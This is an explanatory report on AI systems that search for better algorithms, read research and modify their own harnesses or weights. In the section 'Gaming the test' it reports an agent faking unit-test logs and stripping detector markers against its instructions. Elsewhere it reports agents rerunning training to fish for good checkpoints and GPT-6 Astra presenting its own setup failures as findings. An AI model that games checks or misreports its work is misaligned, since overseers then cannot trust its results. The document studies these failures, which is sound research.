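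Searches that skip such checks often overfit to the test. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four program-search systems. On programming contest problems, the systems could see a public score, and the researchers later rescored the winning programs on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, one system's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

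### Tuning or new ideas

Kahn reports that critics said autoresearch had rediscovered AutoML, older software that automatically searches for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Karpathy's task, running each method three times for 24 hours each. The classical methods could adjust only 14 settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, while the code-editing agents could change anything in the training file. The table shows the average of the best scores.

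| Method | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | about 0.991 |
| Agent editing code, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES, a classical method | 0.9785 |
| Agent editing code, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical method | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The agent with Claude Opus 4.6 effectively tied with TPE, since the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between runs. Being able to rewrite the code therefore did not measurably help compared with adjusting 14 numbers. However, the test predates the newest models, and the stronger model did much better than the weaker one at editing code.

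The combination did best because the two methods have different weaknesses. CMA-ES builds a precise statistical model of which settings work, but it uses no knowledge of how language models train. The language models could supply that knowledge but made poor use of earlier results. In two methods where a language model helped to choose from the fixed list of settings, 48% and 61% of attempts ran out of memory, about as many as with random choices (56%). In the combined system, CMA-ES proposes all the settings, and on 30% of attempts the language model receives the CMA-ES statistics and can change the proposal.

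Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar pattern. The most common edits in their 121 runs adjusted numbers, but edits that brought in an outside software library, made the code more efficient or changed its structure were more likely to raise the score. On mathematical tasks, they also took programs from the middle of a run and used a classical method to tune the numbers in each, with only 24 evaluations. This matched or beat the final result of the whole search in 13 of 15 comparisons.

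The searches also wasted a lot of effort. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. The winning program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of the 100 attempts in a run contributed nothing to it.

Some of this waste is easy to remove. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that build prediction models from tables of data. An agent exploring several branches at once kept running into the same bugs because the branches didn't share information about errors. Adding a shared list of known bugs and fixes cut the share of bugs that were repeats from 46% to 7.8%. Over ten runs on each of nine tasks, the number of results good enough for a gold medal on hidden test data rose from 22 to 38. The language model stayed the same, so the gain came from better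 notes within a run.

### New algorithms from proofs

AI also finds algorithms by reasoning, without optimizing a score. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, published by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams in October 2026, gives faster algorithms for two famous problems. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams says that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

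The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and theorists had long assumed that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2. They used this assumption to argue that much faster algorithms don't exist for many other problems either. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refute the assumption with an algorithm whose exponent is 1.9992. Their paper also lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network.

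Program search was poorly suited to finding proofs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear how to score a half-finished proof. But a finished proof, if correct, covers every possible input, so its result can't be due to luck, no matter how many failed attempts came before it.

The new algorithms matter to theory but won't make AI faster by themselves. For a list of a billion numbers, n² is only about 1.7% larger than n¹·⁹⁹⁹², and the extra work in a complicated algorithm could easily cancel that out. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the atoms in the observable universe, for the new exponent to halve the number of steps. AI training spends most of its computing time multiplying matrices, and neither problem is a significant part of training.

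AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result has a similar limit. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method since 1969 needed. Applied repeatedly to larger matrices, this lowers the exponent that describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size from about 2.807 to 2.792. But the 1% reduction in Gemini's training time came from the new block sizes, which left the multiplication method unchanged.

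### Which problems suit program search

Program search works best when an evaluator is fast, gives partial credit and is hard to game. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. A program's speed is a good target because a computer can measure it and run tests to check that the program still works. Willison describes how Lütke used a version of autoresearch on Liquid, Shopify's software for building web pages. About 120 experiments made it 53% faster on a benchmark, while 974 existing tests checked that the changes hadn't broken anything.

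Algorithms for training large AI models are much harder to improve. An agent can run 288 five-minute experiments a day, but only 12 month-long ones a year. Karpathy proposes having agents tune small models and then try the most promising ideas on progressively larger ones. This works only if gains on small models carry over, and at the largest scale there is little budget for repeating a run to rule out luck.

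It is also hard to tell from a few successes how much the method speeds up AI research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classes the AlphaEvolve and autoresearch speed-ups as anecdotes. It points to public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where people compete to train a small model as quickly as possible, because they let researchers compare agents' contributions with human progress over time.

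The spam filter is a good fit because it trains quickly and its test is easy to make more precise. With 2,400 test emails and an accuracy of about 96%, the random choice of emails gives the score a standard deviation of 0.4 points, nearly as much as the 0.5-point gain from weight averaging. With 240,000 emails, the standard deviation would fall to 0.04 points. Scores would still vary between training runs, so the agent would still need to train each version several times.

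## Does reading new research help AI find better algorithms?

Most of the program searches in the last section used ideas from the code they were given and from what the model had learned in training. The spam-filter agent also read new research, and took weight averaging from a paper that had come out that morning. Reading new research is worthwhile only if it leads to changes that work and that the agent wouldn't have tried anyway.

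### What a paper can supply

A paper can give an agent a method to copy, such as weight averaging, or identify the cause of a problem. For example, if a paper shows that small spam filters make most of their mistakes because people mislabelled the training emails, the agent can clean the labels instead of adjusting the model. A paper may also report failed experiments, which saves the agent from repeating them. Papers are a weaker source for this because researchers publish few of their failures, and Zabaleta and Lin found that models miss most of the limitations that papers do report.

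Better ideas also make the agent's test results more trustworthy. Suppose 3 of every 100 changes the agent tests help, all 3 pass, and each useless change has a 2.3% chance of passing by luck. The agent keeps 3 good changes and about 2.2 useless ones, so 57% of the changes it keeps help. If reading raised the number of good changes to 10 in every 100, the agent would keep 10 good ones and about 2.1 useless ones, and that share would rise to 83% with the same test.

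### Reading before coding: llama.cpp

In April 2026 SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, added a reading phase to autoresearch. Its engineers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, four rented machines and told it to speed up llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. They measured how fast llama.cpp ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights.

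At first the agent worked from the code alone. It tried four small changes to llama.cpp's most heavily used arithmetic. Three made the program 0.6% to 0.9% faster and the other made it 2.8% slower, all within the random variation between runs. The agent concluded that the processor was spending its time waiting for memory. To generate one token, llama.cpp has to read the entire model, about 0.6 gigabytes. At 49 tokens a second, that is roughly 30 gigabytes a second, close to the machine's limit, so faster arithmetic couldn't help.

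SkyPilot reasonably uses this as an example of knowledge that isn't in the code. But the agent wrote in its notes that the diagnosis came from the four experiments, so the example isn't evidence that reading papers helps.

Reading helped more with the next step. Between rounds of experiments, the agent searched arXiv and studied rival programs, including a faster variant called ik_llama.cpp. Several of the papers were about fusion, which combines operations so that the processor goes through the data once instead of several times. The agent then noticed that llama.cpp's code for graphics chips already fused two steps that its code for ordinary processors ran one after the other. Nothing in the ordinary-processor code looked wrong, so an agent that read only that code would have had little reason to change it.

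Rival code was more useful than papers. SkyPilot traces two of the five successful changes to ik_llama.cpp and the graphics-chip code. The agent also tried an ambitious fusion from the paper Blockbuster, but llama.cpp's compressed weight format ruled it out without deeper changes. In another case, reading mainly saved effort. The agent learned that a technique from ik_llama.cpp had made prompt processing 2.9 times as fast, then confirmed that llama.cpp already used it.

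The agent ran more than 30 experiments in about three hours and kept five changes. This cost about $29, including $9 for the language model.

### How much faster llama.cpp became

In SkyPilot's main result, llama.cpp generated text 15% faster on an Intel machine and 5% faster on an ARM one. The table gives speeds in tokens per second, with the standard deviation over five runs. The largest of the five changes works only with flash attention, an optional way of computing attention that llama.cpp already offered.

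| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, generating text, flash attention on | 41.4 ± 19.2 | 47.6 ± 0.6 | +15.1% |
| ARM, generating text, flash attention on | 94.1 ± 19.9 | 98.8 ± 2.6 | +5% |
| Intel, processing the prompt, flash attention on | 241.2 ± 2.2 | 244.2 ± 1.8 | +1.2% |
| ARM, processing the prompt, flash attention on | 293.0 ± 2.5 | 298.6 ± 4.3 | +1.9% |
| Intel, generating text, flash attention off, three changes only | 48.9 ± 0.5 | 49.3 ± 0.4 | +0.9% |
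| Intel, processing the prompt, flash attention off, three changes only | 210.7 ± 0.6 | 216.0 ± 1.5 | +2.5% |

The two largest gains, in text generation on Intel and ARM, are the least reliable. SkyPilot advises trusting a result only if its standard deviation is below 2% of the average, but the standard deviation of the "before" figures is 47% of the average on Intel and 21% on ARM. Four runs at 50 tokens a second and one stalled run at 7 would produce exactly the Intel average and standard deviation. In that case, the typical run was slightly faster before the changes than after them. The Intel machine also generated text faster with flash attention off and no changes (48.9 tokens a second) than with it on and every change in place (47.6).

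The gain is also suspiciously large. SkyPilot estimates that matrix multiplication takes up about 95% of the running time, and the agent's changes affected only the rest. Eliminating the rest entirely would have made the program only about 5% faster. SkyPilot argues that attention matters more during text generation and that the changes made speeds steadier, which would explain why the spread shrank on both machines. It also warns against relying on the exact percentages, because other customers' jobs on the same hardware can slow a run.

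The best-supported gain, the 2.5% in the last row, came from three changes that SkyPilot doesn't trace to any particular outside source. So the test shows that reading gave the agent ideas it would probably have missed, but it gives little evidence that those ideas made the program faster.

The experiment also had no control. SkyPilot compared four attempts before the reading with more than two dozen after it, by which time the agent knew that memory was the bottleneck. A second agent that spent the same three hours without reading might have found several of the same changes. This was one project, and SkyPilot has an interest in the result because the set-up runs on its software. Its engineers also tried more established programs, such as PostgreSQL and SQLite, but the gains there were no larger than the noise.

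### Giving the agent the answer

A better test would compare two copies of the same agent with the same budget, only one of which has the paper. InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, is close to this design. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked agents to invent a new method for post-training, the stage in which a model learns from practice tasks after its first training on text. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access.

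The models in the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, hadn't seen the SDPO paper in training. Fable 5 made no real improvement on the baseline. Sol reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. Owen and Bye put Sol's gain at 15% of SDPO's after comparing methods at similar training times and counting only legitimate gains. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

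Epoch then tested newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result.

Knowing the method therefore seems to help, but much of the difficulty lies in making it work. The evidence that knowing it helps is weaker, because Astra is newer than Sol and might have done better without any memory of SDPO. The Fable 5 experiment avoids this problem by using the same model throughout. However, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may partly explain a low score. SDPO is also only one method, and it may be unusually hard to reproduce.

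InnovationEval also shows why it is hard to measure what reading adds. Sol had no internet access, yet Owen and Bye think its small improvement came from copying earlier methods. A model learns much of the older literature in training, so switching off its search tool mostly removes papers from after its knowledge cutoff and the exact details of older ones. Those recent papers are the ones that matter for a system that monitors new research. A cleaner experiment would give otherwise identical agents either recent papers on the problem or equally long papers on another topic, so that both groups spend the same effort on reading.

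### Six days with an open question

Many research questions don't come with a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two such questions, taken from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables normally handles.

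For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness had six days to write a paper, with full web access, $3,000 for its language model and a separate budget for graphics chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months working on the same question.

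Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. But the reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject".

The agents ran into trouble when their first ideas failed. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, although it had more than 100 hours left. It had tested them mostly on real tables with artificial changes. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful signals. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa,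 its reviewer, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

Little of what the agents read made it into the finished papers. The personas paper cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the original, and the tables paper cited 36, compared with 69. More criticism didn't help either. AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished PDF, raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They could have afforded to start again, since they had spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according to R&D World.

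Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had mostly worked without one. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, much of it on testing hypotheses, and it also ended with a negative result and no new method.

### What two rejections can show

Two failures rule out near-certain success on such questions, but they are otherwise weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both questions 25% of the time, and one that succeeded 78% of the time would fail both about 5% of the time.

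The way the agents failed is more informative. Two models in two harnesses gave up on promising ideas after weak tests, and the logs show this step by step. A small budget is also unlikely to explain the low scores, because the agents in the main runs left more than half of their money unspent.

The scores could be biased. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team disclose that they are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they had to write up even a null result. Newer models than Opus 4.8 might do better. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test a version of the agent without web access, so their study shows that good reading wasn't enough, but it can't show whether the reading helped.

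Blind peer review has given more favorable results. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. But conference decisions depend partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of three gets in is 49%. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

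### New to the program or new to the world

Much of what an agent gets from reading is existing techniques that are new to the program it is improving, and these can be very valuable. Claude Code found a fused operation in llama.cpp's graphics-chip code that was missing from the code for ordinary processors. Weight averaging was also an existing technique that was new to the spam filter. Meta, too, uses papers as a source of ideas for its own systems.

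It is hard to test whether a model can come up with a new idea, because it may have seen the idea in its training data. InnovationEval avoids this by using a method published after the model's training data end, so that rediscovering it counts as a new idea for the model. The shadow evaluations use questions whose answers are not yet public. Agents did not match the researchers in either test. In Continuous Knowledge Metabolism, fewer than 6% of the hypotheses that a model drew from a field's papers matched later work.

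Some newer models do better on narrower problems. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares models on a contest to train a small image classifier the fastest. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started from a record-setting program and got most of their gains by cutting its training from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable added innovations to an existing solution. The post's title also ranks Fable first for "specification gaming", which means satisfying the wording of a task while missing its purpose.

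*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) tested AI models on the work of Epoch's own staff and found that they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on which Epoch grades its employees. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

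The next round, in November, included the newest models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This is possibly because models reuse existing ideas and settle for first attempts. Sol seems to have copied earlier methods in InnovationEval, and the personas agent kept the first method it tested. However, Epoch's tasks cover the work of one organisation that studies AI trends, and designing algorithms may require different skills.

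*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Post-training and safety researchers credited people with all of them. Researchers who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought their own judgment of which ideas deserve attention was still better than the AI's, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

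An agent that imports methods instead of inventing them is also limited in how fast it can improve an algorithm. Suppose researchers have published 20 methods that the spam filter doesn't use, and each would remove 2% of its remaining errors. An agent that adopted all 20 in its first month would cut errors by about a third (1 − 0.98²⁰). If one more such method appeared each month, the agent would cut the remaining errors by about 22% over the next year. The error rate would drop steeply and then decline more slowly, which is the opposite of compounding. Reading faster wouldn't change this, because once the agent had caught up, its pace would depend on how quickly other people published.

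## Can an AI system improve itself?

An agent that imports published methods improves the program it is working on, but the agent itself stays the same. Several research groups have built systems that change their own harness or weights, and most of these systems raised their scores on coding or mathematics tests. Only a few experiments have tested whether they also became better at improving themselves.

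### From proof to testing

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is the strictest design of this kind. It works on its task while searching for proofs about its own code. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), it accepts a rewrite only after proving that the change leads to higher expected utility, meaning a better average result on the goal its designers specified. If the assumptions behind the proof are right, the machine can't make itself worse.

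Useful changes to an AI agent almost never come with a proof that they help. Suppose a coding agent could add a tool that shows it part of a file instead of the whole file. To prove that this helps, the agent would have to work out how a model with billions of weights will behave with the new tool on bugs that nobody has reported yet. Running both versions on a set of known bugs is much easier, though it shows only whether the change helps on those bugs.

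Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia took the easier route in 2025. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that edits its own Python code and keeps an archive of the versions it has produced. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reconstructed each round from the public logs:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
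2. A reasoning model usually reads the parent's log of a task it failed, and proposes a general improvement to the agent.
3. The parent edits its own code to carry out the proposal.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on 50 or 60 more if it does well enough. Working agents can then become parents themselves.

An agent with score s and c children gets picked with a probability proportional to

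σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has four children gets a selection weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27. The system therefore often returns to versions that aren't the best so far. Some of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

Over 80 rounds, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agent gave itself better tools for viewing and editing files, a step that checks its fixes, and a record of earlier attempts. It also learned to write several solutions and choose among them.

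The developers repeated the experiment with parts switched off. When the original agent edited all its descendants, so that no agent edited itself, the best SWE-bench score was 39%, 11 points lower than with self-editing. When each new agent replaced its parent, with no archive, the best score was 23%. Each version ran only once on each benchmark, so luck could explain part of the 11-point gap.

The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, stayed frozen. A better harness can make fuller use of the model's abilities, for instance by catching a broken fix before the agent submits it, but it can't add knowledge the model lacks. The separate reasoning model that proposes the edits, o1, doesn't improve either. Sakana AI lists improving the models' training as future work.

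### What the edits contributed

Rong He found no evidence that edits were more likely to fix the failure that prompted them than the parent agent's other failures. The system picks the failure at random, so the parent's other failures serve as a control group. Across 145 edits, the new agent solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The test would have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points for the chosen task about nine times out of ten. In one run, three different failures from two software projects all led to the same proposal, to let the agent replace a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

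The edits could still be useful, because the system requests general improvements, and an edit that helped equally with every failure would produce the same result in this test. But the average edit gained only 1.1 points on SWE-bench, and a typical one fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

The score could still climb because the edits varied so much. Rong He estimates that their real effects had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. If those effects follow a bell curve around zero and the system keeps the best of ten variants, the winner will on average be nearly 9 points better than its parent, even after allowing for noise in the scores. In a simulation of the whole run with edits whose average effect was zero, the median best score was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. The simulation uses settings from the real run, so it shows that selection could explain the rise but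 doesn't rule out other causes.

The logs also show that edits didn't get better as the agents did, as they should have if self-improvement compounded. The average effect of an edit fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. Self-editing did help by producing more agents that worked at all. When agents edited themselves, 49% of SWE-bench attempts left a working agent, compared with 33% for the fixed editor, whose success rate dropped as the agents became better and less like the original. On Polyglot the figures were 75% and 23%. This benefit is limited because the success rate can't exceed 100%. On SWE-bench it was 43% in the first half of the run, so the number of working agents per attempt could grow from there by a factor of at most 2.3.

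*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that earlier systems base each self-edit on one agent's attempt at one task, and adds edits based on several tasks or on another agent's attempt at the same task. The broader evidence may help the editor, but Rong He's controlled experiments suggest that good evidence isn't enough. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, repaired a failed question 20 points more often when it saw that failure than when it saw a similar one, but these repairs didn't reliably raise its score on new questions. In an earlier experiment, revising a sound set of instructions lowered the score by 19 points on average, often because the revision dropped the line on how to format the answer.

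### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns a failure into a proposed change to the agent, and the agent couldn't alter that step. This step suited coding, where solving tasks and editing an agent's code take the same skill, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't become better at programming.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, first published March 2026) combines two agents in one program. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent edits the program, including itself. In a test that asked for accept or reject decisions on machine-learning papers, the system's score rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a human-designed reviewer. The starting score was 0% only because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from fixing that. When the meta agent could not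 be changed, the median score stayed at 0%.

The meta agent wrote itself a tool for tracking scores and a memory for lessons. According to one note, generation 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, while generation 64 was better balanced. By generation 66 the agent was accepting 94% of papers, and the next note contains a plan to correct this.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a test close to the swap test needed to show compounding. They moved agents that had evolved on paper review and robot control to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each combination of meta agent and task agent ran for 50 rounds with the meta agent frozen. The table shows the median gain over five runs.

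| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points |
| Original | Evolved on the other jobs | 10 points |
| Evolved on the other jobs | Original | 62 points |
| Evolved on the other jobs | Evolved on the other jobs | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, so the system had learned something general about how to improve agents. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the original task agent again scored 0% for answering in the wrong format. An unknown share of the 62 points came from fixing the format, which the original meta agent usually failed to do in 50 rounds.

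The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep editing themselves, the systems with a head start reached 64% and those without one reached 61%, a difference that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues note that gains are harder to make when scores are already high. When the system started from a grader that people had built, it raised the score from 67% to 70%. So the evolved improver made faster progress but ended with a score that was hardly higher. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

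### Outgrowing the test

All these systems use a benchmark to decide which versions to keep, so they can overfit to it, as program searches do. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods that started from the same harness and model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chose versions by their scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The paper's own method, ELITE, used no task scores. It made several separate edits to the same agent, had the model read the resulting code and combine the compatible edits, and checked only that the new agent ran properly.

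| Harness | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two systems that trained on SWE-bench Pro gained more than 26 points there and almost nothing elsewhere. But with a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and Sakana AI had found that its evolved agent also worked better with other models and programming languages. The starting point may explain the difference. An agent that solves 20% of tasks probably has more general faults left to fix, such as clumsy file editing, than one that solves 60%.

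A fixed test also limits how far a system can improve, because a self-improving agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it", as Alex Iacob says in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluator improve too. For writing scientific papers, which has no automatic test, the system keeps one AI reviewer unchanged for a period to score all the AI writers. Meanwhile, rival reviewers compete to predict which real papers human reviewers accepted, so human decisions still guide the process. At the end of the period, the best reviewer takes over, and the system deletes its predecessor's scores because they followed a different standard.

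For coding, where tests are available, the search also used feedback from an evolving code reviewer. The table shows the share of new DeepSWE tasks that GPT-6 Astra solved with a plain harness and with two evolved ones. DeepSWE is a benchmark of long engineering jobs. Reasoning effort is how much the model thinks before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Plain harness | Harness evolved with a fixed test | Harness evolved with a changing reviewer |
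|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The changing reviewer helped at every level of reasoning effort, but its lead over the plain harness shrank from 13 points to 3 as effort increased. More reasoning therefore gave the frozen model much of the benefit that the evolved harness provided at low effort.

The results are weaker for tasks without an objective test. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of those from a writer evolved with a fixed reviewer, but no person judged them. For mathematical proofs, the evolved system averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for one that people had designed. When Iacob and colleagues left their evolved grader off the panel, the evolved system scored 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08. The evolved system also earned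 full marks on fewer proofs, 48% compared with 55%.

AI evaluators have their own biases. The reviewer from the fixed-test system accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues reduced this bias by collecting AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them. The new reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at about the same rate and still matched 80% of the human decisions.

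### Gaming the test

Sakana AI's agent cheated in some runs. It was supposed to check its code with unit tests, small programs that confirm each part works, but instead of running them it wrote a fake log showing that they had passed. The log became part of its context, so in later steps the agent treated the code as tested.

The researchers then asked the system to fix this habit and scored its attempts with a detector. The detector relied on special markers in the agent's output that showed when it had really used a tool. Some versions reduced the faking. Another got a perfect score by removing the markers, which its instructions forbade, so the detector could no longer find any faking. The researchers caught this because the archive records every change.

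The fake log mainly misled the agent, since the benchmark ran its own tests on the finished code. Removing the markers was more serious because part of the evaluator was in code that the agent could edit. The agent in *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has more carefully set limits. It can rewrite its search rules, memory and diagnostic tools during a project, but it can't change the official score or the number of attempts. On ten programming contest problems, it scored 20.5% higher on average than an earlier system that could revise only parts of its search.

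An evaluator that the agent cannot tamper with still has gaps, and Composer exploited some when it learned to avoid risky edits. The problem is harder to manage in a self-editing system, because a version that cheats successfully is used to produce others.

### Editing weights directly

The systems above change code around a frozen model. On 2 November 2026, MIT researchers showed that a language model can also edit another model's weights without any training, by having GPT-6 Astra rewrite part of Qwen3.5-0.8B (Kundu, 2026, *Same Fix, Different Weights*). Qwen tended to repeat itself until it reached its length limit, which happened on 93% of its answers. Astra could read Qwen's weights and run it on 50 batches of practice problems. It traced the repetition to one direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that two of Qwen's layers kept adding to its internal state.

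Removing a direction from a matrix is simple arithmetic. If W is the matrix through which a layer writes its output and u is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new matrix is

W′ = W − α·u·uᵀ·W

where α is the share to remove. If a layer would have written (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then α = 1 leaves (0, 4), and α = 0.05 leaves (2.85, 4). Astra changed 131,072 weights this way, or 0.016% of the model. Answers that hit the length limit fell to 33%, and the score on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

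When Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% with a different edit, near the edited model's output. Part of that edit made the choice of each next word more random, as a higher temperature setting would, and this part alone raised the score to about 21%. Neither Astra nor Claude could improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops.

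Random changes are sometimes enough to fix loops. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied hundreds of random edits to the same model, one at a time. The best reached 14.0% on MATH-500, about the same as a simpler edit that Astra had also proposed. Astra's main edit scored 49.5% in their tests, so its analysis of the weights clearly mattered.

### Do weight edits build on one another?

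Astra edited a different model, but in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own 27 billion weights. In each session, the model saw its graded answers to practice problems, wrote code to inspect and change a copy of its weights, and could run the model up to 20 times. The software blocked all training. Before submitting an edit, the model saw how the edited copy did on practice problems that the session couldn't otherwise use, and could withdraw the edit.

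In eight such sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The Rio Times reports that the edits raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points on problems the model hadn't seen, and that the smallest gain was not statistically significant. The best edit, which raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, changed one setting in every linear-attention layer. These layers control how quickly the model forgets earlier text. The gain again came from leaving fewer answers unfinished.

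Fan and colleagues plot the accuracy of "the model in use" after each session, and it rises each time. Every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last one, so the rise doesn't show a system building on its own progress. Three independent results would come out in rising order one time in six by chance. The original model also did all the editing, so the experiment can't show whether an improved model is a better editor.

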